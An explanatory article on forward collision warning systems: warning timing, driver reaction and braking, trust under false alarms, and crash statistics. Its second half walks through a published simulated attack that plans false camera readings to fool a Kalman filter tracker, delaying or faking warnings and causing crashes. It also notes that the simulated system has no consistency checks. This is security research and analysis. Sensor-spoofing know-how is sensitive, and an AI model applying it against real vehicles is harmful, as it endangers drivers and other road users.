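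In the automatic emergency braking runs, a safety driver held the speed constant manually and did not brake. A cone beside the track marked the last point for steering safely around the dummy, and the driver swerved there if the car had not braked. Satellite positioning equipment measured each car's movement 100 times a second, and the team recorded the audible warning. They compared the time to collision at the start of mild braking (2 meters per second squared) and at the start of strong braking (more than 5 meters per second squared).

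The warning came a median of about one second before automatic emergency braking (AEB) began. AEB then went from mild to strong braking almost at once, when the time to collision (TTC) was short. Adaptive cruise control began mild braking over a much wider range of TTC values, in a few runs above 3.6 seconds, and braked strongly only in about the last second.

The one second runs from the warning to the car's own braking, not to the impact. In these two cars, a driver who reacted in 1.2 seconds would typically still have been moving toward the pedal when AEB started. That may be acceptable while AEB works, because AEB needs no reaction time and brakes harder than 0.4g, so it can start later. A car that only warns has to warn earlier to give its driver the same chance.

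Cellina and colleagues analyzed 20 AEB runs at speeds of up to 70 km/h (43 mph), and the safety driver had to step in during four of them. AEB stopped the car every time below 40 km/h and less reliably above that. It also failed more often when the driver had held the speed less steadily, perhaps because the system treated the changes as a sign that the driver was in control. That comparison rests on 12 runs, and the researchers call their results exploratory. They also combined the two cars' results, so the one-second median may not describe either car well.

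European rules allow even less time. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking if the car is closing too fast for AEB to prevent the collision and the system can detect the danger that early. Otherwise, the warning must come as soon as the system detects the danger. For pedestrians, the 2020 text only requires a warning by the time braking starts. A January 2026 proposal would have aligned the car-to-car requirement with those for pedestrians and cyclists, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists it as withdrawn.

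### Why carmakers don't simply warn earlier

An earlier warning would help slow drivers and make the system more tolerant of errors. If the MathWorks rule allowed drivers 1.7 seconds to react instead of 1.2, the light in the opening case would turn red five meters sooner. The modeled driver would then still have enough time if the warning came about 13 frames late, instead of three.

But drivers often close in on a car ahead without being in danger. A driver about to change lanes and overtake may come within 28 meters at the same speeds as in the opening case. The light stays yellow under the 1.2-second rule but turns red under the 1.7-second rule. That red light is a false alert, even though the sensors measured everything correctly.

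Sensor errors add to the problem. *Designing the Waveform Bandwidth and Time Duration of Automotive Radars* (2020) points out that for a radar of a given quality, a designer can reduce missed alerts only by accepting more false ones, and vice versa. A better radar can reduce both.

Drivers react at different speeds, which makes it harder to choose when to warn. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers for Design of Active Safety* (2014) describes setting the timing by fixing an acceptable probability of an accident, such as 1%, and then minimizing false alarms. In the paper's calculation, more than 60% of warnings were false alarms when one setting was used for all drivers, because a warning early enough for drivers who react slowly is unnecessary for those who react quickly. Adjusting the timing to each driver's reaction time would reduce false alarms.

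Simulations in *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) showed a similar split. All the simulated drivers reacted in 1.3 seconds but differed in how aggressively they drove. With an early setting, 87% of the warnings were useful for cautious drivers, who caused no accidents. Less cautious drivers received so many false warnings that, according to the paper, real drivers would probably switch the system off. Some warnings still came too late to prevent a crash.

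Warning drivers earlier gives them more time to react, but it can reduce safety overall if it causes too many false alerts. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) examined warnings sent to cars over a mobile network and found that an alert less than three seconds before impact came too late for the driver to stop. Raising the threshold produced more false positives, which may teach drivers to ignore alerts, according to the paper.

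Regulators try to limit false alerts as well as late ones. The UN regulation says that false warnings should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. The US standard in the Federal Register includes two tests for false activation but does not prescribe when the brakes must engage. Production systems seem to give few false alerts on motorways. *Emergency braking systems*, from the German transport ministry (BMV), reports a study in real traffic that found no false warnings or false braking on motorways, apart from a few cases at construction sites.

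Some carmakers let the driver choose an earlier or later warning. The 2019 Euro NCAP protocol required laboratories to test such cars at the middle setting. A driver who finds the alerts annoying and chooses the latest setting has less time to react than the test result suggests.

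## How drivers respond to true, false and missing warnings

In the opening case, the driver takes exactly 1.2 seconds to react, brakes at exactly 0.4g and obeys every red light. Real drivers vary in all three, even when nobody has interfered with the sensors. They also adjust to the system over time. If a warning fails to appear, a driver who has come to depend on warnings may be worse off than one who never had them.

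### How long drivers take to brake

Drivers brake sooner for events they expect. Green's 2000 review put the typical reaction time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for a common surprise such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a rare one such as a vehicle suddenly entering the driver's path. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) cites these values but argues against relying on them. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* describes experiments in which drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object.

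Average reaction times don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most to a warning system. Nobody can brake instantly, but a distracted or confused driver can take several seconds, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Suppose reaction times are log-normally distributed, as is common for such data, with a median of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale. The spread is invented, but it gives plausible results. About 5% of drivers would take more than 2.1 seconds, and about 2% more than 2.5. In the opening case, where the driver has about 1.4 seconds to start braking, roughly a third would hit the lead car.

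Reaction times vary between drivers, which explains much of the gap between studies that use 1.2 seconds and those that use 2.5. Euro NCAP's 1.2 seconds is close to an average. US highway designers conventionally allow 2.5 seconds because a road has to give nearly every driver room to stop, so both values could describe the same group of people.

Researchers also measure response time between different events. They may start timing at the warning, when the lead car's brake lights come on or when the danger first becomes visible. They may stop when the driver's foot leaves the accelerator, when it touches the brake or when the car begins to slow.

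In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam videos to 46 young drivers, who pressed a key to show which side of the road a hazard was on. When warning beeps began half a second before the hazard, drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared. When the beeps and the hazard began together, they responded after an average of 289 milliseconds. The early warning was more useful, even though drivers took longer to respond to the beeps themselves (577 milliseconds, compared with 289 for the later warning).

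Markkula and colleagues went further and questioned whether a braking driver is reacting to any single moment. They analyzed recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, 357 in all, involving cars, trucks and buses. To measure urgency, they used looming, which is how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's eye. Dividing the growth rate $\dot{\theta}$ by the image's current size $\theta$ gives roughly the inverse of the time to collision (TTC):

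$$\tau^{-1} = \frac{\dot{\theta}}{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{\text{TTC}}$$

In the opening case, looming is about 0.4 per second when the light turns red and 0.7 when the driver starts to brake. In the recordings, drivers typically started braking less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner in more urgent situations. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to the brake lights ahead may therefore have spent part of that time looking at a car that did not yet seem dangerous.

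In 11 of the recorded events, the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or closest approach. The researchers excluded these events because they contained no response to analyze. Distributions of measured reaction times therefore leave out the drivers who most need a warning.

### How hard they brake

The alert rule assumes that the car slows at 0.4g from the moment the driver brakes, but a real driver takes time to press the pedal. Markkula and colleagues described each braking maneuver with three straight lines: a constant acceleration before braking, a steady increase in braking, and a constant level of braking. Drivers increased their braking faster in more urgent situations.

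The cost of a gradual start is easy to calculate. If braking builds up steadily over $r$ seconds to a deceleration $a$, and the closing speed is $v$, the driver needs this much more distance than with instant braking:

$$\frac{vr}{2} - \frac{ar^2}{24}$$

A driver who takes half a second to reach 0.4g at a closing speed of 10 meters per second needs about 2.5 meters of extra distance. The driver in the opening case had only 1.8 meters to spare, so this delay alone would cause a crash. Harder braking more than makes up for the delay. A driver who took a full second to reach 0.8g would need about 11 of the 14.6 meters available.

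Estimates of how hard real drivers brake depend on which events researchers select. Markkula and colleagues cite studies in which drivers often, though not always, braked nearly as hard as the vehicle and road allowed. For their own data, reviewers identified near-crashes using a guideline of braking above 0.5g or an equally sharp swerve, which would exclude drivers who avoided trouble by braking gently.

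Drivers braked much more gently in a newer set of recordings. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied drivers who took control back from Level 2 systems. When the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 meters per second squared, or about 0.34g, and 17% of drivers exceeded 5 meters per second squared. Drivers braked harder when they were closing in faster or had less time left. Most of these drivers probably had enough room to brake gently, so the figures do not show that they would have braked too gently in an emergency. But they are a reason not to treat 0.4g as a cautious assumption.

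### What a warning adds

A warning is most useful to a driver who is looking down. *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project* (Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues, 2005) tested this on a track with real cars. The lead vehicle towed a mock car, and a trained test driver with an extra brake pedal sat beside each participant. An experimenter distracted the participant just before the gap to the mock car unexpectedly began to close. The test driver had to intervene in 13.2% of surprise trials without a warning and 6.8% of those with one.

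The warnings helped only when the distracting task made participants look down, and made no apparent difference when participants were mentally occupied but still facing the road. With warnings on, every intervention came in a trial where the participant was looking down at a phone when the warning began.

In a separate experiment, the team blocked the participant's forward view during the approach and then suddenly restored it, to imitate a distracted driver who looks up at a warning. Participants braked successfully without help in more than 85% of these trials. Age and gender made little difference in any of the experiments. Most drivers seem able to judge the danger and respond quickly once they see it, and getting them to look seems to be the harder part.

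NHTSA's tests of different kinds of warning support the same conclusion. The kind of warning affected how long participants took to respond after it began, but had no significant effect on how long they took once they could see the road again or on how hard they braked. A tug from the seat belt worked best, but 17 of the 32 trials with some form of it (53%) still ended in a crash. That is far worse than the 6.8% intervention rate on the track, probably because of differences in both the time each test allowed and how well the warnings worked.

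The track results may also explain why some experiments find no benefit. In the simulator study *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*, drivers took longer to brake in near-collisions when they were warned than when they were not. The paper suggests this may be because the drivers were not drowsy or distracted by a task. A driver already watching the lead car learns nothing from a warning and may lose time working out what it means.

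Published reaction times can make warnings look more reliable than they are. Kiefer and colleagues calculated their 85th and 95th percentile reaction times only from trials in which the test driver did not intervene. This leaves out the participants who responded too late or not at all.

### Acting on a warning and relying on silence

A driver can depend on a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the system warns. Reliance means relaxing when it is silent, assuming it would have warned of any danger. A driver may do one without the other, for example by braking at every alert but still watching the road closely.

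False alerts mainly reduce compliance, and they are hard to avoid because crashes are rare. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered about 49,000 miles with warnings switched on. They received about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would get about 100 warnings, 45 of them false. Many of the other 55 would concern situations the driver had already noticed. Song and Wolfe cite driving data in which only a small share of warnings involved a near-collision.

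After enough false alerts, drivers may respond less often or check the road before braking. In the opening case, the driver has less than a fifth of a second to spare for checking.

Missed alerts make drivers rely on the system less only if they notice them. According to research that Lees and Lee review, people lose trust in an automated aid when it misses something they can easily see for themselves. Someone who watches the road and brakes for a stopped car will notice that the warning light did not come on, but someone looking at a phone may never find out, especially if the lead car speeds up again and nothing happens. The drivers who rely on the system most are therefore the least likely to discover that it has failed.

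### Random false alarms and understandable ones

Lees and Lee tested whether false alarms and unnecessary alarms do the same damage. A false alarm, such as one on an empty stretch of road, seems random to the driver. An unnecessary alarm has an obvious cause, such as a car that drifts toward the lane and moves back, but the driver does not need it.

Sixty-four drivers aged 20 to 35 took a simulated city drive of about 27 minutes at 35 mph. They were split into four groups of 16, each with a different system, and half of each group also performed a distracting search task on a touchscreen. All the drivers encountered the same 17 events. Twelve, such as a vehicle slowing gently to turn right, looked mildly risky but required no action. Four developed in a similar way but required the driver to brake or steer. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

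The accurate system gave alarms only for the five dangerous events. The other two each gave 12 unnecessary alarms as well, so only 29% of their alarms were useful. One gave these alarms during the 12 harmless events, and the other gave them 100 meters before or after, more than six seconds away at that speed.

| System | Alarms | Trust (1 to 5) | Response in the four gradual dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|
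| None | 0 | Not applicable | Slowed less and steered more |
| Accurate | 5 | 3.3 | Slowed more and steered less |
| Unnecessary alarms | 17 | 3.8 | Braked most often, slowed more and steered less |
| Random false alarms | 17 | 2.5 | Slowed less and steered more |

Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 3.35 meters per second (7.5 mph). They braked at only 35% of the random alarms and slowed by only 0.23 meters per second. Part of this difference comes from the events that accompanied the unnecessary alarms, because some drivers braked for those events even without an alarm. But drivers who heard the alarms braked more often than any other group in the same situations.

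The effects persisted when drivers faced real danger, and two systems with the same 29% accuracy changed compliance in opposite directions. Drivers who had received random false alarms braked about as little as those with no warning system and more often had to swerve. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms trusted their system about as much as those with the accurate one, and braked more often.

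Distracted drivers released the accelerator faster with any of the three warning systems, even the one with random false alarms, than with no system. Among drivers without the distracting task, those with no system or with unnecessary alarms reacted faster than those with the accurate system. Lees and Lee suggest that drivers with the accurate system may have relied on it too much and waited for the alarm.

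Lees and Lee could not directly test how drivers respond to a missing warning, because their systems never missed a dangerous event. The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects, and the groups did not differ significantly when a car suddenly emerged. Crashes were rare in every group. Drivers heard an alarm every minute or two for half an hour, which is very different from hearing one every 100 miles for months. Lees and Lee warn that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying.

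Later research supports the main distinction. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an experiment with 80 drivers in which false warnings made the system less effective and less acceptable. Drivers accepted an unnecessary warning more readily if they understood the reason for it. The review *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* reports the same about older drivers.

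Drivers can also comply too readily. *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* reports that participants in its experiments on vibrating warnings often braked when they did not need to. It suggests that they had learned to trust a highly reliable signal, and that repeating a simple task had made braking automatic. A driver who trusts the system this much will respond quickly to a true alert, but also to a false one when another car is close behind.

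### Whether drivers with warnings take more risks

Drivers who rely on warnings might follow more closely or look away more often, but the evidence is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite an on-road study in which drivers with forward collision warning responded faster when the gap became short but tended to keep shorter gaps overall. Lees and Lee see preliminary evidence in their experiment that warnings can make drivers more cautious, because drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked more often in mildly risky situations.

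These results may be compatible. Drivers could learn to leave more room from a system that warns of mild risks, while one that warns only of an imminent crash gives no such feedback and may make a short gap feel safer.

It is also uncertain whether drivers with a warning system look away from the road more. In the experiment by Lees and Lee, they did not complete significantly more searches on the touchscreen or start them sooner. That is mildly reassuring, but only 32 of the drivers were given the search task, the pay encouraged all of them to do it, and nobody had time to develop a habit.

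Crash records are a better test because they include the effects of any new habits. PARTS combined police-reported crashes from 13 US states with equipment data on 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020. Vehicles with only forward collision warning had 16% fewer crashes in which they rear-ended the vehicle ahead, and 19% fewer such crashes with injuries, according to Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear end crashes* (2022). For vehicles that also had automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 49% and 53%.

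Out of 100 such crashes without either system, a warning would prevent 16 and automatic braking another 33. This fits with many drivers responding late, too gently or not at all. A later study by PARTS, which the nonprofit MITRE runs, found that AEB prevented up to 52% of rear-end crashes in newer models (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). Carmakers had almost stopped selling warning-only cars by then, so the 16% mainly describes older designs.

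Large trucks may benefit somewhat more. The U.S. Department of Transportation's research summary *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) draws on video that commercial fleets recorded between 2017 and 2019. Professional drivers in company vehicles may respond to warnings differently from private motorists, so the 22% reduction does not necessarily apply to cars.

These reductions are well below some early forecasts. The review of technology for older drivers cites estimates that FCW could prevent up to 20% of all US crashes if every vehicle had it. Rear-end collisions made up about 22% of US crashes in 2005, according to Lees and Lee, so a 16% reduction in these collisions would prevent about 3.5% of all crashes. The forecasts may have been higher partly because the review's definition of FCW includes some systems that brake.

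The 16% already accounts for any crashes that happen because warnings make drivers less careful, so FCW seems to do more good than harm as long as it usually works. The figure is much weaker evidence of how drivers who are used to the system fare when it fails, because such failures are probably too rare to affect the total.

### Failures that the car does not announce

Most recent experiments on silent failure involve cars that steer or control their own speed. A driver whose car has only FCW is already using the pedals to continuously adjust the gap and doesn't have to take over first, so these experiments probably overstate how slowly that driver would respond. They may also overstate how easily that driver would notice the failure, because a driver can see or feel a car steering badly, whereas a missed alert doesn't change the car's motion.

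*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied an obvious failure. Forty drivers used a simulated Level 3 system, which lets the driver do something else until the car asks for help. They could watch videos on a tablet. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly toward the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. In the early-failure group, trust began to recover within ten seconds of the second swerve and eventually returned to its earlier level, although nobody had explained or repaired the fault. Drivers watched the road more during the failure and then went back to the videos just as quickly. If a dramatic swerve has such a brief effect, one missed alert that ends harmlessly may have even less, but the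 short drive is little evidence of what people remember the next day.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined a failure with no warning. The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h (31 mph). They could steer but not brake. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path.

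In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, and both could apply force to the wheel at any time. In the other, called traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel to take over completely. Drivers reacted more slowly with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came closer to hitting a motorcyclist. The experimenters used a different sign of driver action to measure reaction time in each mode, which may explain part of the difference. But the smaller safety margin with traded control suggests that staying involved in the steering helped.

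Participants who reacted later tended to report a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Drivers' sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how ready they are to respond.

The experiment probably understates the effect of surprise, because the participants knew the system might fail and it then failed in all eight of their automated trials. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as general findings about drivers. The participants could only steer, so the study provides no braking times that would apply to FCW.

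Even drivers who are watching may not act. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments with Level 2 systems in which some drivers hit an object with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In the paper's own track test, a hidden human driver imitated a Level 3 system and braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Only 2 of the 34 participants analyzed intervened. Doing nothing was the right choice because the "system" was behaving correctly, but the result shows how readily people leave an emergency to a car after a few hours of good performance. A car with only FCW gives its driver no such experience, since it never avoids anything by itself.

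Wang and Zhou's study contains 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, in cars that either used their factory Level 2 system or ran software based on OpenPilot. After removing planned maneuvers such as turns and lane changes, they analyzed 6,206 takeovers. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

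The danger often continued to grow after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision (TTC) in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. It took a median of about 2.1 seconds for the car to stop closing in or for TTC to return to its earlier level.

TTC can keep falling even when the driver brakes hard enough to prevent a crash. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared, divided by the gap. In the opening case, that threshold is 6.9 meters per second squared when the driver starts to brake, and braking at 0.4g provides only 3.9. TTC would therefore fall for about another 1.6 seconds, although this braking is just enough to prevent the crash.

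For takeovers that involved braking, the average TTC was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This figure matches the reaction time in the alert rule only by coincidence, because it marks the low point of an average curve, and many drivers had begun to act before the system switched off. Takeover times depend heavily on the situation. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

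The recordings also contain possible tracking failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings do not show whether a sensor, the tracker or another component was at fault. These events are in the data because the drivers noticed the danger and took over. In a warning-only car with a similar error, a driver who relied on the system would have received no warning.

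## A planned attack on a forward collision warning

The tracking failures in the takeover recordings happened at random moments. An attacker would want the error to occur exactly when the warning light should turn red. In the warning study, first released in December 2020, Ma and colleagues showed how to plan this.

The researchers simulated two crashes. In one, the red light comes on half a second late and the driver hits the lead car. In the other, the red light comes on when there is no danger, and the driver brakes in front of a car following closely.

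### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in the study knows the whole warning system, including the Kalman filter's settings and the alert rule. In each frame, the attacker also sees the true readings and can calculate what the tracker would have estimated without the attack, but does not know future readings.

The attacker can change only the camera's distance and velocity readings, not the radar's. Ma and colleagues chose the camera because the image-recognition networks behind it are known to be easy to fool, and they say the same method would work on radar. They leave the physical attack that would produce the false readings to later work.

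Each false reading must also be plausible, with a distance between 0 and 75 meters and a relative velocity between −30 and 30 meters per second. Some tests add a limit on how far a reading may be from the true one.

These limits are fairly weak because they apply to each reading separately. The camera's velocity reading normally agrees with the change in its distance reading, but the two disagree when an attacker changes mainly the velocity. The distance reading then falls by half a meter per frame while the velocity reading implies a growing gap. A simple comparison would expose the contradiction, but the simulated system doesn't make one.

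### A driver who watches only the light

The modeled driver never looks at the road, brakes after 24 frames (1.2 seconds) of red, and releases the brake after 24 frames of yellow or green.

Any change of color restarts the count, so a single wrong frame matters more when the attacker is faking a warning than when hiding one. One red frame among green ones has no effect on the driver, so it doesn't spoil an attempt to hide a warning. In the second scenario, where the warning is false, the attacker wants the light to be red from frame 100 to frame 139, so that the driver starts to brake at frame 124. One yellow frame anywhere from 115 to 124 would restart the count too late for the modeled driver to brake, though a real driver probably wouldn't notice a twentieth of a second of yellow.

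### How the attacker plans the false readings

The attacker first chooses a target interval and the color that the light should have during it. The attacker then looks for the smallest changes to the camera readings that produce this color, without changing the light before the target interval begins:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{t \in P \cup T} \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(\tilde{x}_t) = \begin{cases} \text{the wanted color} & \text{for } t \in T \\ \text{the normal color} & \text{for } t \in P \end{cases}$$

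Here $T$ is the target interval, $P$ is the planning interval before it, $\delta_t$ is the change to the camera readings in frame $t$, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the tracker's resulting estimate, and $F$ is the alert rule. The sum is the attack's total effort. In the study, stealth means leaving the light unchanged during $P$.

The formula squares each change, so one large change adds more to the total than several small ones. Ten changes of 1 add 10, while a single change of 10 adds 100. Ma and colleagues point out on their conference poster that an attacker who waits until the last moment needs a much larger change, because the filter smooths out sudden errors.

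Sometimes no set of changes can produce every light the attacker wants, so the attacker's algorithm allows wrong lights but penalizes them by ten billion times the squared size of the violation. In practice, it gets as close to the wanted lights as it can and only then keeps the changes small. The algorithm also replaces the curved boundary between yellow and red with a slightly stricter straight line, which makes the best solution much easier to compute.

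The plan depends on future readings, which the attacker has to predict. The attacker starts from the estimate the tracker would have had without the attack and runs the filter's motion model forward without noise. This gives predicted readings for the rest of the attack and a full set of planned changes, but the attacker applies only the change for the current frame. The true reading in the next frame usually differs a little from the prediction, and the attacker replaces the old plan with a new one. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

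Replanning matters because the attack that takes the least effort pushes the tracker's estimate only just across the boundary into the color the attacker wants. With a fixed plan, a small prediction error could leave the estimate on the wrong side.

### A red light that comes half a second late

The first scenario is the opening case, simulated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Without an attack, the light turns red in frame 98. The attacker's target is a green light from frame 98 to frame 107, which delays the first red light by ten frames. (One sentence in the paper gives the wanted color as red, but this is a misprint.)

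The attack produced all ten green lights and left the earlier yellow ones unchanged. Most of the changes were to the velocity. They began around frame 70, almost a second and a half before the target interval, and increased sharply around frame 100.

The driver therefore starts to brake in frame 132 instead of frame 122. The gap is then 9.58 meters, and braking at 0.4g takes 12.76 meters, so the cars collide.

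In the model, the cars do crash, but the crash is not severe and depends on the driver braking gently. At 0.4g, the equipped car hits the lead car at a relative speed of about 5 meters per second (11 mph). Braking at about 0.53g would avoid the crash, and so would reacting in less than 0.9 seconds. At 0.8g, the driver could take about 1.5 seconds to react to the late warning and still avoid the crash. These figures, like most of the checks below, are calculated from the study's numbers.

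Drivers who react more slowly fare worse. If a driver takes two seconds to react, the attack raises the impact speed from about 7 meters per second to about 9.4, so the warning has almost no effect.

Ma and colleagues tested how large the changes have to be. With changes capped at 14 (meters for distance and meters per second for velocity), the attacker got none of the ten green lights. A cap of 16 gave four, and 18 was the smallest whole number that gave all ten. The changes have to be large because the radar correctly reports a velocity of −10. If the filter weighted both sensors equally, the camera would have to report about +10, a change of 20, to bring the average to zero. The false distances and the filter's acceleration estimate may explain why 18 was enough.

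But the attacker may not need a green light. The modeled driver treats yellow and green alike, and many production cars show neither. In frame 107, the true gap is about 22 meters and the true closing speed is 10 meters per second. At that distance, the alert rule gives yellow if the estimated closing speed is below about 9.3 meters per second. Lowering the tracker's estimate by about one meter per second would therefore have kept the light yellow for all ten frames, while a green light requires lowering it by ten. With equal weights, the camera's velocity would have to be wrong by only two or three meters per second, instead of 18.

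The study did not test this version. If the rough calculation is right, an attacker could delay a warning with changes much smaller than the cap of 18, and a check designed to catch errors as large as the cap could miss them.

### A red light when there is no danger

In the second scenario, the equipped car travels at 27 meters per second, and the lead car pulls away at 28. A third car follows 7 meters behind the equipped car at the same speed as the equipped car. The light should be green throughout, but the attacker wants it red for 40 frames, from 100 to 139.

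The modeled driver would brake from frame 124 until frame 164, or for two seconds. If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4g)(2)^2 = 7.84 \text{ meters}$$

This is more than the 7 meters available, so the cars collide after about 1.9 seconds of braking, about a tenth of a second before the driver would have released the brake. Their relative speed at impact is about 7.4 meters per second (17 mph), which is higher than in the first scenario.

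The attack produced every light the attacker wanted except the one in frame 100, and the result is still a crash. It also turned 58 earlier lights from green to yellow. A green light requires an estimated velocity of zero or more, while a red light requires the lead car to be approaching and already too near. The filter's estimate cannot change that much in a single frame, so the attacker has to start shifting it early, and the light turns yellow along the way.

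This is also the source of the false deceleration described earlier. The attacker wants the lead car to seem to approach, but the false camera velocities rise from frame 88 to frame 96, which makes the drop that starts in frame 97 much steeper. Velocity readings cannot go below −30, so a higher starting value allows a larger fall. The resulting false deceleration produces a red light by frame 101. The plausibility limits cover the distance and velocity readings but not the filter's acceleration estimate, so nothing in the simulated system rejects this impossible deceleration.

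The scenario is less convincing than the attack on the filter. At 27 meters per second, a car covers a 7-meter gap in a quarter of a second. Following the common advice to stay two seconds behind would mean a gap of 54 meters, and the driver behind would then have almost six more seconds to respond to the same false braking.

*CARLA Simulation Demos of Kalman Filter Attacks on Forward Collision Warning* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) shows both crashes in simulated videos and assumes that the driver behind is distracted. But the short gap is the main reason the car behind hits the equipped car. Even an attentive driver who reacts to the brake lights in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 0.4g would still hit it, at a little over 4 meters per second, though braking at 0.8g would prevent the crash.

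The driver of the equipped car also has to brake for two seconds while the lead car is visibly moving away. That is much harder to believe than the first scenario, in which a driver who isn't looking doesn't brake in time. However, a warning can lead to dangerous braking even without an attacker. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* notes that a driver who brakes hard after a warning forces the cars behind to slow down or brake hard too, which creates new hazards.

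### Whether planning makes a difference

Ma and colleagues repeated both attacks with less time to plan, and compared them with those of a greedy attacker who makes no plan. This attacker always raises the camera's distance and velocity readings to the highest allowed values to hide a warning, or lowers them as far as possible to create a false one.

| Scenario and planning time | Planned: wanted lights missed | Planned: earlier lights changed | Planned: effort | Greedy: wanted lights missed | Greedy: earlier lights changed | Greedy: effort |
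|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late warning, none | 1 of 10 | None | 7,100 | 1 of 10 | None | 4,600 |
| Late warning, 1.25 s | 0 | 0 | 4,400 | 0 | 23 | 130,000 |
| Late warning, 5 s | 0 | 0 | 4,400 | 0 | 96 | 290,000 |
| False warning, none | 3 of 40 | None | 33,000 | 3 of 40 | None | 110,000 |
| False warning, 1.25 s | 1 | 14 | 76,000 | 0 | 25 | 170,000 |
| False warning, 5 s | 1 | 58 | 180,000 | 0 | 98 | 350,000 |

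The effort column mixes squared meters with squared meters per second, so it is useful only for comparison. The greedy attacker's 4,600 in the first row is probably a misprint, because pushing both readings to their limits for ten frames should take an effort of about 42,000.

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2021) write in *Demo*, a workshop summary of the study, that the attack fails without planning. The unplanned attack does not produce every light the attacker wants, but both crashes still happen under the study's own driver rule.

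In the first scenario, the unplanned attack missed one light out of ten. The miss was most likely in frame 98, before the false readings had time to affect the estimate. The light would then be red for one frame, green for nine and red again from frame 108. Because each change of color restarts the driver's count, the driver would still brake in frame 132 and crash as before. The worst case for the attacker would be a missed light in frame 107. The driver would then brake one frame earlier, with about 10.1 meters left, but would still need 12.76 meters to stop.

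In the second scenario, the unplanned attack missed the first three red lights. Ma and colleagues conclude that there would be no collision, because the driver would brake for only 1.85 seconds and the gap would shrink by 6.7 meters. But that would leave the cars about 30 centimeters apart and still closing at more than 7 meters per second. Releasing the brake does not restore the lost speed, so the car behind would hit the equipped car about 0.04 seconds later.

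Planning might matter more with a real warning system. If a single red frame set off a full chime, for instance, a distracted driver might look up in time. In the first scenario, a driver who responded to a flash in frame 98 would brake in frame 122 and avoid the crash. An attacker who wanted to be sure of hiding the warning would then need to control every frame, which 1.25 seconds of planning made possible.

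Planning did not always reduce the effort the attack required. In the first scenario, 1.25 seconds of planning cut the effort by more than a third, and further planning time brought no improvement. In the second, the effort rose from 33,000 without planning to 180,000 with five seconds of it, because the algorithm makes almost any amount of extra change to get one more light right. More of the earlier lights also turned yellow. Ma and colleagues describe the attack as easier with more planning, by which they mean that it comes closer to producing the wanted lights.

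The greedy attacker did slightly better on the target. Given at least 1.25 seconds, it produced all the wanted lights in both scenarios, including the one in frame 100 that the planned attack missed. But it also caused a wrong light in nearly every earlier frame.

The effect of those wrong lights depends on the display. In the first scenario, the greedy attacker turned yellow lights green, a change that would be invisible in a car that shows only red warnings. In the second, it turned green lights red, so the modeled driver would brake sooner and cause the same kind of crash earlier than planned.

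The main advantage of planning is that the attacker can make smaller changes to the readings. With 1.25 seconds to plan the late warning, the planned attack took about a thirtieth of the greedy attacker's effort. Smaller changes should be easier to produce with a physical attack and harder for an automatic check to detect. The study did not test either attack against such a check, apart from the limits on distance and velocity.

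### What the simulation leaves out

The study used one recorded run for each scenario, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. It involved no human participants, no real car and no automatic braking.

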